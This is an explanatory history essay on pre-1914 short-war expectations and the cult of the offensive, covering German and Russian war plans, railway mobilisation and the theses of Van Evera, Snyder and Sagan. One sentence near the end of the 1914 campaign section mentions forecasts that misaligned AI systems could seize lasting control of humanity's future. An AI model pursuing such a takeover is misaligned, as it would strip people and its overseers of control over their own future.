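# Short-War Illusions and the Cult of the Offensive before 1914

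## The war planned in 1914 and the war that followed

When the First World War began in the summer of 1914, both sides opened with large offensives in Western Europe, and the German army set out to defeat France in about six weeks. Many soldiers, politicians and ordinary citizens expected the whole war to be over within months, but it lasted until the armistice of 11 November 1918. Historians call the expectation of a quick war the short-war illusion, a phrase that L. L. Farrar popularised in writing about 1914. They use "cult of the offensive" for the belief, held beyond what the evidence warranted, that attackers have the advantage and that attack is the best answer to security problems. The two usually went together, but Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, who commanded the German army in August 1914, feared a long war and still wanted to attack at once.

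### Two alliances and two fronts

Europe's great powers formed two blocs. Kronenbitter (2019), in *Alliance System 1914*, traces the first to a secret treaty of October 1879, in which Germany promised to help Austria-Hungary if Russia attacked it. Italy joined them in 1882, forming the Triple Alliance. The second bloc began with France and Russia. Their general staffs, the officers who planned for war in peacetime and directed operations in wartime, signed a military convention in 1892, and the two governments turned it into an alliance in January 1894. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Contemporaries then began to speak of a Triple Entente, though Britain had made no formal commitment to fight.

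On paper these were defensive treaties. The Franco-Russian one had the most military detail. It required France and Russia to mobilise at once, without consulting first, if any member of the Triple Alliance mobilised. France would field 1.3 million men against Germany, and Russia 700,000 or 800,000, quickly enough that Germany would have to fight in the east and the west at the same time.

Kronenbitter attributes the war more to uncertainty within the two blocs than to their rigidity. Nobody could be sure that Italy would honour its treaty (it stayed neutral in 1914) or that Britain would fight, and governments that doubted their allies took larger risks to keep them.

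For German officers, the central problem was a two-front war against France and Russia. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, chief of staff until 1888, thought such a war inevitable within a few years of Germany's victory over France in 1871, according to *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, an article in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. His successors decided to fight the two enemies one after the other, starting with France because Russia was too large to defeat quickly. Alfred von Schlieffen set out the plan in a memorandum of December 1905. German troops would march through neutral territory around the French fortresses, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilisation began, and then go east. The General Staff never worked out the eastern half of the Schlieffen Plan.

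### Mobilisation by railway

These plans relied on armies made up mostly of reservists, who would be called up for war. Prussia had beaten its neighbours in the 1860s with a modest standing force and a large reserve of trained civilians, and other governments copied the system. According to House's *Toward Combined Arms Warfare* (1984), Germany in 1900 had about 545,000 men on active duty and could field about three million in war, while Russia could go from under 900,000 to more than four million.

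Mobilisation brought the army from its peacetime to its wartime strength and moved it to the frontier. Reservists reported to their depots, drew uniforms and rifles and joined their units, which then travelled by train. In Germany the main movement ran from the fifth to the fourteenth day of mobilisation, according to *Railroads During Mobilization*. A freight car held up to forty men or eight horses, and trains on the main lines averaged only 30 kilometres an hour. *Railroads Mobilization* describes the slow pace as deliberate, since it left slack for breakdowns. By the middle of August the railways had brought forward some 2.07 million men and 400,000 tons of material. The Cologne Gazette, as reported in *German Mobilisation* (1914) in New Zealand's Evening Post, counted 5,000 trains and two million men in nineteen days.

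Nothing on this scale had been possible a generation earlier. Europe's railway track grew from 105,000 kilometres in 1870 to 290,000 in 1914, according to Ham's *War by train timetable*. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes figures from the historian Martin van Creveld showing that a double-tracked line could carry twelve trains a day in 1870 and sixty by 1914. Russia needed a month or more to mobilise and concentrate its troops, which Cvetkovski's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014) puts at no less than twice the time that Germany and Austria-Hungary needed.

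Germany hoped to beat France during that lag, but the lag was shrinking. France was financing new Russian railway lines towards the German border, and from about 1910 German intelligence could see Russian mobilisation speeding up.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Derrick finds this too strong and treats the railways as a catalyst for a conflict rooted in the alliances. But Taylor's line fits one German decision fairly well. In 1913 the younger Moltke, the elder's nephew and chief of staff since 1906, cancelled the alternative plan for sending most of the army east, which left Germany with no plan to fight Russia without attacking France first.

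### Preemptive and preventive war

A state may strike first for two different reasons. It fights a preemptive war because it believes that the enemy will attack within days and that whoever moves first will gain an advantage. In a preventive war, no attack is imminent, but the state expects its relative strength to decline over the coming years and would rather fight now.

German chiefs of staff repeatedly asked for a preventive war, the elder Moltke in 1875 and 1887 and Schlieffen in 1905. The civilian leadership refused each time, and 1914-1918-Online suggests that Schlieffen probably lost his post because of his request. By 1912 the General Staff calculated that Russia would be strong enough by 1917 at the latest to leave Germany little prospect of victory. That December, the younger Moltke said of a war, "the sooner, the better".

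In the last days of July 1914, both kinds of reasoning pushed German officers in the same direction, because Russia was growing stronger every year and was also calling up its army that week. Their motives are therefore hard to separate, and historians who stress one or the other give different accounts of why the war began.

### The wars of 1866 and 1870-71

Confidence in a quick decision rested on events that older officers could remember. Prussia declared war on Austria on 14 June 1866, beat the main Austrian army at Königgrätz on 3 July and signed a peace on 23 August, ten weeks after declaring war.

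The war with France four years later looked even more instructive. The elder Moltke had argued since 1843 that railways were a better military investment than fortresses, and in 1860 he gave the Prussian General Staff a railway section, according to HistoryNet. In 1870 trains helped him mass 462,000 men on the frontier against 270,000 French, by Derrick's figures. On 2 September, about six weeks after France declared war, Emperor Napoleon III surrendered at Sedan with more than 100,000 of his soldiers.

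Soldiers across Europe concluded that the side that mobilised faster and concentrated more men could win the first great battle, and that this battle would settle the war. In 1906 the French general Bonnal predicted that the next war would be decided less than a month after it broke out.

But France kept fighting after Sedan. The emperor's government fell, a republican one continued the war, and German troops besieged Paris from 19 September 1870 until an armistice on 28 January 1871. 1914-1918-Online's *Western Front* likens this second phase, which Germans called a *Volkskrieg* or people's war, to an insurgency. Some 45 days passed between the declaration of war and Sedan, and 148 between Sedan and the armistice, so more than three quarters of the war came after the battle that had supposedly decided it. The officers who took 1870 as their model were mostly remembering the campaign up to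 Sedan.

France had fought alone in 1870, but in 1914 it had Russia and, as it turned out, Britain on its side. After a defeat, coalitions could draw on shared men and resources. In Kronenbitter's view, this was the main achievement of the pre-war alliances, which failed to keep the peace but made a long war easier to fight.

### What had happened to firepower

Armies in 1914 had different weapons from those used at Sedan. House describes two waves of change. The first, between about 1827 and 1870, gave armies rifled breech-loading weapons, so that an infantryman could hit a target nearly 500 metres away and reload while lying down. Prussia won its wars with weapons of this kind.

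The second wave of improvements in firearms came in the 1880s and 1890s. Magazine rifles let a soldier fire several rounds before reloading. With smokeless powder, his shots no longer produced a cloud that blocked his view and gave away his position. Hiram Maxim's machine gun of 1883 used the energy of each shot to load and fire the next one.

Artillery changed at least as much. Field guns had always jumped backwards when they fired, so their crews had to push them back into place and aim again. The new explosives made the jolt worse, as Stevenson notes in a study of field artillery. Quick-firing guns, most famously the French 75-millimetre, solved the problem by letting the barrel slide back on a carriage that stayed in place, so the crew could keep firing at the same target. Barbed wire, which American ranchers had adopted in the 1870s to fence in cattle, could now keep attacking infantry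 exposed to this fire.

Shells did more damage in the war that followed than machine guns, though people often blame the machine gun for most of the slaughter. In the French army, shells caused 60 per cent of wounds and bullets 34 per cent, according to 1914-1918-Online's *War Losses* (2014).

Movement on the battlefield had hardly improved. Once a soldier left his train he walked, and horses pulled his guns. 1914-1918-Online's *Military Developments of World War I* (2015) explains the later deadlock by this mismatch between movement by rail and movement on the battlefield. Attackers who were willing to accept heavy losses could usually take the enemy's front trench and often the second. By then the leading infantry was exhausted, its artillery was firing at the limit of its range, and messages went back by runners, who might be killed on the way. Fresh troops had to cross broken ground on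 foot while the defender brought up reserves by road and rail. How much of this anyone could have known before 1914 is disputed, because the wars of the preceding decades had offered evidence for both sides.

### August to December 1914

Soldiers distinguish three levels of war, and the campaign of 1914 is hard to follow without them. The U.S. Army's *Levels of War* defines the tactical level as the methods that win battles and engagements, the operational level as the planning and conduct of whole campaigns, and the strategic level as the use of armed force to reach national objectives. Success at one level does not automatically bring success at the level above, as the U.S. Marine Corps' campaigning manual, *MCDP 1-2* (1997), emphasizes.

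Germany ordered mobilisation on 1 August 1914 and counted 2 August as the first day. Its troops entered Belgium on 4 August. Britain treated the invasion as grounds for war and joined France and Russia the same day. Heavy howitzers smashed the forts of Liège and Namur, and the German right wing swung down towards Paris. Farther south, the French attacked into Alsace and Lorraine, the provinces they had lost in 1871, and failed with enormous losses.

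The Germans fought extremely well at the tactical level in these weeks, but their campaign was failing operationally. The armies on the right had the farthest to march, supply was difficult over such distances, and the men were exhausted. A gap opened between the First and Second Armies, and British airmen spotted it. From 5 September French and British troops pushed into the gap in what became the Battle of the Marne, and the Germans had to fall back. They were in retreat on 10 September, the fortieth day of mobilisation, by which Schlieffen had wanted the French army destroyed.

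Russia had meanwhile put its troops into the field sooner than the Germans expected. A German army crushed one Russian force at Tannenberg in late August, but the war in the east continued.

After the Marne each side kept trying to get around the other's open flank to the north until they reached the sea. German attacks at Ypres in the autumn and a French attack in Artois in December failed against trenches that were still quite rudimentary. By the end of the year two lines of trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea. The French army had 310,000 men killed in its first four months of war, nearly twice as many as in ten months at Verdun in 1916.

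Germany was now fighting the war that its planners had spent decades trying to avoid. The younger Moltke broke down and lost his command in September. His successor, Erich von Falkenhayn, believed that Germany could not win a prolonged war on two fronts. A war of attrition followed, in which the outcome depended on which side first ran out of men, material or will. 1914-1918-Online argues that constant innovation produced the stalemate in the west, since defenders answered every improvement in attack with deeper and more complicated defences. The eastern front, with fewer men per kilometre, remained more mobile, but neither side won a quick, decisive victory there either.

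The fighting lasted fifty-one months. 1914-1918-Online estimates that about ten million soldiers died, while older counts range from 9.2 to 9.5 million. Germany and Russia each lost around two million, Austria-Hungary about 1.5 million, and France, with its colonies, 1.4 million, or roughly one in six of the men it had mobilised.

Historians disagree about why capable professional officers planned a quick war when the last one in France had dragged on for months after its decisive battle. Some blame a cult of the offensive, the interests of armies as organisations and an optimism that both sides shared, while others think the planners knew the odds and gambled. A second question is how much the failure of 1914 should count against other confident forecasts of fast, decisive victory. The most consequential of these today concern the possibility that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict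 with what their makers or humanity want, could seize lasting control over humanity's future before anyone organised a defence.

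## Van Evera's case that belief in the offensive helped cause the war

The explanation that blames a cult of the offensive owes most to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984), who argued in *The Cult of the Offensive* that mistaken ideas about attack were a principal cause of the war. In his account, soldiers, politicians and the public all came to believe in the offensive in the decades before 1914. He does not claim that this belief was the only cause, and argues that it did harm mainly by worsening other dangers, including German ambition, tight alliances and the rush to mobilise.

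### How general the belief was

Van Evera quotes soldiers and politicians from across Europe. In Germany, Schlieffen held that "Attack is the best defense", and August von Keim, who founded a pressure group for a larger army, called the offensive "the only way of insuring victory". Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army in 1914, said in 1912 that it "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". The British general R. C. B. Haking wrote that the offensive "will win as sure as there is a sun in the heavens", although Britain had recently fought a costly war against entrenched Boer riflemen in South Africa.

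Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, observed in 1909 that Russia's enemies were preparing "rapid and decisive blows" and concluded that Russia must do the same. Even in neutral Belgium, some officers wanted to attack. "We must hit them where it hurts," they said, because they thought the great powers would otherwise ignore their country.

In his 1932 memoirs, Joffre wrote of "le culte de l'offensive" and admitted that it had been a little unreasoning. The title of Marril's (2014) article, *L'offensive à outrance*, describes all-out attack as a doctrine shared by all the great military powers in 1914.

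Quotations like these show that many influential men talked this way, but they don't show how many disagreed, and generals have reasons to sound confident in public. Van Evera finds the belief in milder form outside Germany and France. War plans are better evidence because they committed armies to act on the belief, and he notes that every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Jack Snyder looked at armies' interests as organisations to explain why they in particular favoured attack.

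Some of these officers knew that new weapons helped defenders on the battlefield. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular author, accepted that defence was the stronger form of fighting, yet thought attack far superior in "the conduct of war as a whole". He also argued that the growth of armies favoured attackers, because a defender would need longer to move so many men to meet an attack.

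Others trusted in morale. The French captain Georges Gilbert claimed that the offensive "doubles the energy of the troops", and British officers thought that spirit mattered more than ever under modern conditions. Charles de Gaulle, then a young lieutenant, saw the theory fail in August 1914. *Unjustly Accused*, an article defending the French general Ferdinand Foch against the charge that he belonged to the cult, quotes de Gaulle's recollection that "not all the courage in the world could withstand this fire".

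### Foch's arithmetic

Foch, who had taught at the French staff college and commanded the Allied armies in 1918, also tried to prove the attacker's advantage with numbers. In *The Principles of War* he answered the objection that better firearms must favour the defender. He replied that any improvement in firearms would in the end strengthen "a cleverly conducted attack", because a good attacker gathers more rifles at a chosen spot than the defender has there.

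Foch gave the example of 2,000 men attacking 1,000. If every rifle fires one shot a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every rifle fires ten shots a minute, the attackers fire 10,000 more. He concluded that faster rifles increased the attacker's superiority. Van Evera presents the passage as a claim about machine guns, but Foch's example has ordinary rifles on both sides.

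The subtraction is correct but almost useless, because the attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders in both cases. If the two sides were equally exposed, faster rifles would end the fight sooner, with the same winner and about the same losses. But attackers have to cross open ground while defenders lie behind cover, so a defender's bullet is much more likely to hit someone.

Suppose, for illustration, that one defender's bullet in 100 hits a man in the open and that the crossing takes ten minutes. At one shot a minute each, the 1,000 defenders fire 10,000 bullets during the crossing and hit about 100 attackers. At ten shots a minute, they fire 100,000 and hit about 1,000, half the attacking force.

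Now suppose the attackers keep up their full rate of fire as they advance, which is a generous assumption. If one in 1,000 of their bullets hits a man under cover, they hit about 20 defenders with the slow rifle and 200 with the fast one. (For simplicity, this ignores that men who are hit stop firing.) With slow rifles, 1,900 attackers arrive to face 980 defenders. With fast ones, 1,000 arrive to face 800, and the attackers' two-to-one advantage has nearly gone.

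Foch did take some account of the attackers' exposure to fire, allowing that they would have to advance more carefully. He also thought that rifle-range results misled soldiers in peacetime, because nobody could measure morale on a range. His example was the Alma in 1854, where French troops stormed heights that, he said, the Russian defenders would have held in any peacetime exercise. This is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on range results, but it does not make his calculation correct.

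### Would other states join the stronger side?

Conquest also depends on how other states respond. Political scientists call it balancing when states combine against a threatening state, and bandwagoning when they join it in the hope of safety or a share of the gains. Balancing brings the conqueror new enemies with each victory, while bandwagoning makes the next victory easier.

According to Van Evera, many German leaders expected other states to bandwagon. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, predicted in February 1914 that Britain would think hard before defending France, since "We have not built our fleet in vain". In 1913 the younger Moltke had advised small countries such as Belgium "to rally to the side of the strong" if they wanted to stay independent. On 3 August 1914, a day before his troops crossed the border, he still hoped for an understanding with the Belgian government.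 Schlieffen had reckoned that if a British army landed, the Germans could trap it in Antwerp, and that Britain would probably give up once France had lost the main battle.

Both countries did fight. This part of the belief matters because a planner who understood how much machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders could still have thought conquest easy if he expected the victims to face Germany one at a time.

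### The five dangers in July 1914

The crisis that led to war began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. With German backing, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia, which supported Serbia, started preliminary military measures on 25-26 July. It ordered mobilisation against Austria-Hungary on 29 July and general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany mobilised on 1 August.

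Belief in the offensive made such a crisis harder to contain because states that think conquest is easy will see even a small change in relative strength as dangerous. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, gives an example in which one side outnumbers the other two to one and a surprise move reverses the ratio. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, neither side can conquer the other before or after the move. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the side that could have conquered its rival can now be conquered by it.

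Van Evera calls a situation "offence dominant" when conquest is easier than usual, even if defending is still easier than attacking. In his 1984 article he derived five dangers from offence dominance and looked for each in 1914.

Van Evera argues that states pursue more aggressive policies when they believe in the offensive, partly because expansion looks easy and partly because their own borders look unsafe. One German general expected to beat France in two weeks, then turn on Russia, then restore order in the Balkans. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Fear also hardened Russia's position. Its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, warned that if Serbia fell, Bulgaria would be next, and Germany would end up on the Black Sea with southern Russia at its mercy.

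Talk of national survival was not always sincere. Van Evera quotes a German foreign secretary who privately admitted in 1910 that neither France nor Britain wanted war, and he accepts that German elites used such talk to protect their position at home. But he argues that the public believed it, and that this allowed or even forced the government to expand.

The second danger is that striking or mobilising first brings an advantage. On 29 July Joffre told the French cabinet that, once German preparations had begun, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed calling up reservists. Bethmann Hollweg feared that falling behind Russia would expose East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia as well. A head start is worth seeking only if the enemy does not notice it at once, so Van Evera also checks what officials believed about secrecy. Sazonov apparently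 thought that Russia could mobilise without Germany's knowing immediately. The German ambassador caused "real stupefaction" when he walked into the Russian foreign ministry carrying a red mobilisation poster.

In fact governments usually spotted secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in a day or two, so moving first gained at most two to four days. Not everyone thought such a lead decisive. Falkenhayn, then the Prussian war minister, seemed content at one point for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia. Van Evera concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive", and he partly blames the reserve system.

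Belief in the offensive also makes small future changes in strength frightening, which widens the "windows" for preventive war. German generals had pressed for such a war for decades, but in 1914 they had in mind a specific Russian programme to enlarge the country's peacetime army by 40 per cent in four years. Jagow wrote on 18 July that he did not want a preventive war, but that "if the conflict should offer itself, we ought not to shirk it". Austrian ministers made similar arguments about Serbia. During the war, Bethmann Hollweg conceded that it had been preventive "in a certain sense".

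This reasoning assumed that Russia could use extra soldiers to conquer territory. If German leaders had thought that a smaller army could hold off a larger one, they could have let Russia complete its military programme. Belief in the offensive therefore applied to the enemy's attacks as well as one's own, so someone could hold it and still be pessimistic about Germany's prospects.

Governments that think so much is at stake are also more willing to use a fait accompli, a sudden move that leaves others to accept the result or fight. The ultimatum to Serbia and the declaration of war on it were moves of this kind, and Germany and Austria-Hungary planned a third, which was to defeat Serbia quickly before anyone could intervene. Kurt Riezler, the German chancellor's adviser, summed up the strategy as "fait accompli and then friendly towards the Entente". The strategy left the other powers little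 time to warn Germany that they would fight. Van Evera thinks this mattered because he judges that Germany narrowly preferred peace to a world war, though he says the missed warnings made no difference if Germany wanted the war.

The last danger was secrecy, which did the most damage in the case of the plan to attack Liège. The Schlieffen Plan depended on seizing this Belgian railway junction before anyone could organise its defence, so German troops had to attack as soon as mobilisation began. The army hid this from Bethmann Hollweg, from the navy minister Alfred von Tirpitz and possibly even from the Kaiser. British and Russian ministers therefore did not realise that German mobilisation meant war. They thought talks could continue after the armies mobilised, and Britain did little to hold Russia back.

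Historians have often blamed such mistakes on mediocre leaders. Van Evera thinks this is unfair, since few governments could have done well with so little information and time. He argues that if Europe's leaders had understood how strong defence was, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have become "a minor and soon-forgotten disturbance".

### Belief, reality and what would refute the argument

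Van Evera's causal claim is about what leaders believed. In the 1998 article, he expands the five dangers to ten and says that a false belief in easy conquest produces the same dangers as a true one. Historians can therefore ask whether statesmen held the belief and acted on it without first settling whether attack was actually weak in 1914. Only the hopeful counterfactual depends on the defence having been strong. If attack was powerful, "cult" is the wrong word, but the belief could still have driven the crisis.

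He also compares European history since 1789 period by period. He finds that war follows the perceived balance between attack and defence more closely than the real one, and that the two differed most from 1890 to 1918. This is suggestive, but the ratings are his own estimates and cover only a handful of periods. Timing is a harder problem. Europe's armies were adopting offensive doctrines from 1892, yet no general war came for more than twenty years, so the belief alone cannot explain why war broke out in 1914. Van Evera can point to two other factors, the growth of the Russian army and a Balkan crisis that, unlike the colonial dispute over Morocco in 1911, guaranteed Austria-Hungary's support for Germany.

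In his lecture notes *Origins of World War I, Part II*, Van Evera tells students that a theory suffers badly when a prediction it makes with certainty fails, and gains most when a prediction that no rival theory makes comes true. Much of the evidence from July 1914 is weak by the second standard. Ambitious governments keep secrets whatever they think about attack and defence, and an army of reservists has to hurry even just to man its own frontier. The remarks linking a day's delay to the loss of whole provinces are stronger evidence, because they make sense only if the speaker thought attackers could advance quickly.

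The theory predicts with certainty that decision-makers believed attack could bring decisive results. Private papers showing that they expected both their own attacks and their enemies' to end in stalemate would refute it. Keir Lieber has since used German records to argue that the planners expected a long war and gambled. If he is right, that would badly damage the thesis, though a general who doubted he could win quickly might still have feared that Russia would overrun Germany later.

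Leaders might also have believed in the offensive without that belief helping to cause the war. Evidence that leaders who distrusted the offensive pushed for war just as hard as those who trusted it would suggest this, as would evidence that Germany wanted war badly enough to start one even against strong defences. Van Evera maintains that the cult was central whether Germany planned the war or stumbled into it, which makes his thesis harder to test against the record of German aims. That record is still disputed, and a contributor to the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF remarks that disinterested scholars cannot agree about the crisis more than a century later.

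James Fearon objected in a 1995 version of *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) that belief in easy conquest could have made governments more careful, because a state risks total defeat in any war when conquest is easy. Van Evera grants the logic but finds very few policymakers who reasoned this way. If historians found archival evidence that many leaders avoided war because they thought attack was so powerful, it would suggest that the belief had the opposite effect from the one his theory claims.

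## Snyder's case that armies favour attack for their own reasons

The general staffs' belief in the offensive is harder to explain than that of politicians and newspaper readers, because officers were supposed to know what modern weapons could do. European observers had recently watched entrenched troops with modern rifles in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904-05. The political scientist Jack Snyder (1984) argued in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* that armies planned to attack anyway because offensive plans served their interests as organisations, even when those plans served the country badly. He made the case at greater length in a book, *The Ideology of the Offensive*.

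Snyder points out that the opening offensives of 1914 all failed and badly damaged the attackers' strategic positions. Germany's march through Belgium brought Britain into the war, and Russia's early attack on Germany used up men and equipment that it needed against Austria-Hungary. He thinks the planners could have foreseen this. Schlieffen's own war games had shown that France could defeat a German attack by moving troops sideways by rail, and that Germany could defeat a Russian attack in the same way.

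### What armies gain from attacking

Snyder argues that planners like attack partly because it reduces uncertainty. An attacker picks the time and place, so its staff can settle the opening weeks of a campaign in advance, while a defender has to wait for the enemy to move and then improvise. The elder Moltke had denied that anyone could plan a whole campaign beforehand, and detailed campaign plans became the norm in Germany only under Schlieffen. The reduction in uncertainty is short-lived, because a detailed plan is useful only while the enemy behaves as expected.

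Attack also helps an army argue for money and men. A force that only has to hold a fortified frontier needs fewer soldiers and shorter training than one that plans to march on an enemy capital. An offensive plan also makes the army more independent of diplomats, who have little left to do once the plan calls for immediate invasion. When Bernhard von Bülow, then Germany's chancellor, learned that Schlieffen intended to violate Belgian neutrality, he deferred to him at once. Officers who promised quick, easy victories raised the army's standing with the public.

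But all armies like money, independence and prestige, so these preferences can't explain why doctrines changed when they did. Snyder argues that the preferences become dogma where civilian control is weak, or where soldiers and politicians distrust each other. In Germany the General Staff turned wholly to attack after Schlieffen's appointment in 1891, with no effective civilian oversight. French officers did the same in 1911, partly to defend long military service against republican politicians who wanted to shorten it. Russia followed at about the same time. Officers in different countries also read the same books and copied the armies they admired, which helped the doctrine spread.

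Snyder adds that planners who think a quick victory is necessary come to see it as possible. Early drafts of the Schlieffen Plan discussed the shortage of troops, supply difficulties and the danger that Russia would attack too soon. Later drafts omitted these problems, though nobody had solved them. When the German staff tested the alternative of attacking Russia first, it added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and gave the German defenders in the west unrealistically few men. War games played around 1900 had shown that a small German force could hold off the French.

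Snyder's theory is narrower than Van Evera's, and he is more sceptical about the race to mobilise. He finds that no army believed a lead of two days would win the war. All of them unloaded their troops well back from the frontier so that a surprise attack could not catch the troops while they assembled.

### Russia plans two offensives

Russia is the clearest case, because its generals had a defensive plan and gave it up. Japan had beaten the Russian army in 1905, and when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, Russia had to give way because its army was unfit to fight. Walsh (2016), in *The Russian Army and the Conduct of Operations in 1914*, describes the 1910 plan as a sober, perhaps realistic, assessment of what the army could do. The plan placed four armies opposite East Prussia and only one against Austria-Hungary, with two more guarding St Petersburg and the Romanian border. Russia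 would effectively abandon its part of Poland, which jutted out between German and Austrian territory, so that the army could mobilise safely farther back.

Critics objected that the plan handed the initiative to the enemy and did nothing for France. The convention of 1892 already obliged Russia to move quickly against Germany, and in staff talks between 1911 and 1913 Russian generals promised to attack soon after the fifteenth day of mobilisation. Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, gives the Russian General Staff's figures for mobilisation time, which were sixteen to eighteen days in 1911 and thirteen to fifteen in 1913. But over the same period, the time needed to bring additional troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia rose to forty days. To keep its promise, Russia would have to attack before all its troops had arrived.

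The generals also disagreed about whom to attack. Yuri Danilov, the General Staff's chief planner, wanted to invade East Prussia. Snyder credits him with the defensive plan of 1910, though Sergeev lists him among its critics. Danilov doubted that Russia could stand up to Germany without France, so he was anxious to keep France in the war. He reckoned that the march on Paris would occupy the main German forces for about sixty days. Mikhail Alekseev, a senior general in the Kiev Military District, which faced Austria-Hungary, wanted to take Budapest and then Vienna. He was confident that Russia could beat the Austrians and still hold off Germany.

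Each general's preference suited his job, since Danilov dealt with the French alliance and Alekseev with the Austrian front. Most field commanders sided with Alekseev, whose plan offered them an advance over flat country. Yakov Zhilinskiy, who had made the arrangements with Joffre, supported Danilov. Snyder reads this as organisational politics, but he also notes that both men had held their views before taking these posts. Their jobs may therefore have given them influence without shaping their opinions.

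Nobody with enough authority made the generals choose between attacking Germany and attacking Austria-Hungary. Russia had five chiefs of the General Staff between 1908 and 1913, and civilian ministers did not settle the matter. The generals agreed at a meeting in March 1912 to attack both, without waiting for mobilisation to finish. They prepared one variant of the plan in case Germany attacked Russia first. Under the other, which they thought more likely to be needed, two armies would invade East Prussia while three (by Walsh's count) or four (by Sergeev's) attacked Austria-Hungary. In Snyder's view either offensive made military sense, but Russia did not have enough troops for both.

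The Russian army's own estimates support Snyder's case. Russian intelligence estimated that Austria-Hungary had 625 to 673 battalions on that front, where Russia had 728. An advantage of 8 to 16 per cent was very small for an army that hoped to encircle its enemy. Against Germany, the General Staff expected to face 16 to 25 divisions.

Some Russian officers had drawn more modest conclusions from the war with Japan. At the Sha-Ho River in October 1904, 400,000 men fought for two weeks, and each side lost about 40,000 without a decisive result. Aleksandr Svechin, then a major, argued that encircling and destroying a whole army was an "extraordinary victory" that commanders could rarely achieve. He recommended a series of smaller operations spread over several months, but the men who favoured a quick decision had more influence on the plan.

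### East Prussia, August 1914

The war also came before the Russian army was ready for it. According to *Az orosz vezérkar 1910–1913-as tervei az Osztrák–Magyar Monarchia és Németország elleni támadásra* (2014), a Hungarian study of Russia's war plans, the Tsar had approved a newer plan that would have taken effect in November 1914. Its planners thought spring 1915 a suitable time to attack. Russia instead went to war under its 1912 plan and sent its First Army into East Prussia on 17 August, less than three weeks after ordering general mobilisation.

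Zhilinskiy, who now commanded both invading armies, ordered them to turn the enemy's two flanks, with the First Army going north of the Masurian Lakes and the Second Army going south. On paper the Russians had enough men. Sergeev counts seventeen and a half of their infantry divisions against fifteen German ones, and they had far more cavalry. But the lakes separated the two armies, so the Germans could concentrate nearly all their forces against one of them.

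The Russian First Army won an early battle at Gumbinnen and then advanced slowly. Farther south, the Second Army marched for days over sandy roads, leaving its supplies behind. Russian trains could not run on the narrower German track, and many supply units were not yet in place because the campaign had started in a hurry. The Germans learned of Russian plans partly from uncoded radio messages. They left a thin screen in front of the First Army, moved the rest of their force south, much of it by rail, and surrounded the centre of the Second Army near Tannenberg in the last days of August. They took about 92,000 prisoners, and the army's commander, Alexander Samsonov, shot himself. In September, as 1914-1918-Online recounts, the Germans drove the Russians from East Prussia in the Masurian Lakes campaign.

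Snyder blames the division into two pincers on Danilov's belief that only a rapid success could save France, which made a risky manoeuvre look necessary and therefore feasible. Walsh offers another explanation, that Russian officers had long favoured the *obkhod*, a deep turning movement meant to frighten an enemy into retreat by threatening his supplies. If Zhilinskiy was following this tradition, the pincers are weaker evidence for Snyder's theory, although the haste and the poor supply still fit it well.

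Walsh also thinks historians have paid too much attention to Tannenberg. The greater danger in late August was in northern Galicia, on the Austrian front, because the Russian high command was trying to mount a third offensive, from Poland into eastern Germany. The French had repeatedly asked for this attack, but the 1912 plan had left it out. After a narrow escape, the Russians concentrated on the Austrians, as Alekseev had wanted all along, and beat them.

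### Sagan's answer that allies needed rescuing

The French requests point to a different reason for attacking. In *1914 Revisited*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1986) accepted that armies have an organisational interest in the offensive but thought Snyder had neglected the political reasons for it. He argued that a state with an exposed ally may have to attack even if its aims are purely defensive. Russia could protect Serbia only by attacking Austria-Hungary. Germany could have turned most of its army on Russia if France had stayed behind its fortresses, and could have defeated France if Russia had done the same.

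Sagan agrees that defensive doctrines would probably have kept the crisis of 1914 from escalating. But he thinks they would also have made it harder to deter attacks on allies. His example is France in 1938 and 1939, when a defensive strategy left it unable to protect its partners in Eastern Europe from Nazi Germany.

Sergeev writes that Russian historians tend to stress their government's loyalty to its allies, which led it to attack in two directions somewhat too early. British and American historians put more weight on Russia's economic backwardness, rivalry among its officials and its isolation from its allies. The result gives the alliance argument some support. The invasion of East Prussia was a disaster for Russia, but it did draw German troops away from France. The younger Moltke took two corps out of the advance on France and sent them to East Prussia, where they arrived too late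 for the battle of Tannenberg.

The argument that armies planned to attack in order to rescue allies works less well for Germany. Austria-Hungary needed help against Russia, yet Germany planned to send most of its army west, and the Austrians complained about this before the war. Sagan therefore explains the German plan by particular opportunities, which may have been good reasons for it: Russia mobilised slowly, the Belgians had left the railway junction at Liège open to capture, and nobody could be sure that Britain would fight.

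Snyder and Sagan continued the dispute in a published exchange, *The Origins of Offense & the Consequences of Counterforce*. Snyder's original article already contains his main possible reply, that an alliance may explain why a country attacks but not why it attacks badly. France needed Germany to keep troops in the east, but that did not require Russia to divide its forces between two offensives and then divide the smaller one again.

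In a 1990 article with Thomas Christensen, Snyder gave alliances a larger role than he had before. The two argued that European states bound themselves tightly to their allies before 1914 because they thought attack had the advantage. On this view, the need to rescue an ally depends partly on this belief, which Snyder had set out to explain. Russia had to hurry because its generals thought France might fall within weeks. If they had expected the French to hold, they could have mobilised fully before attacking.

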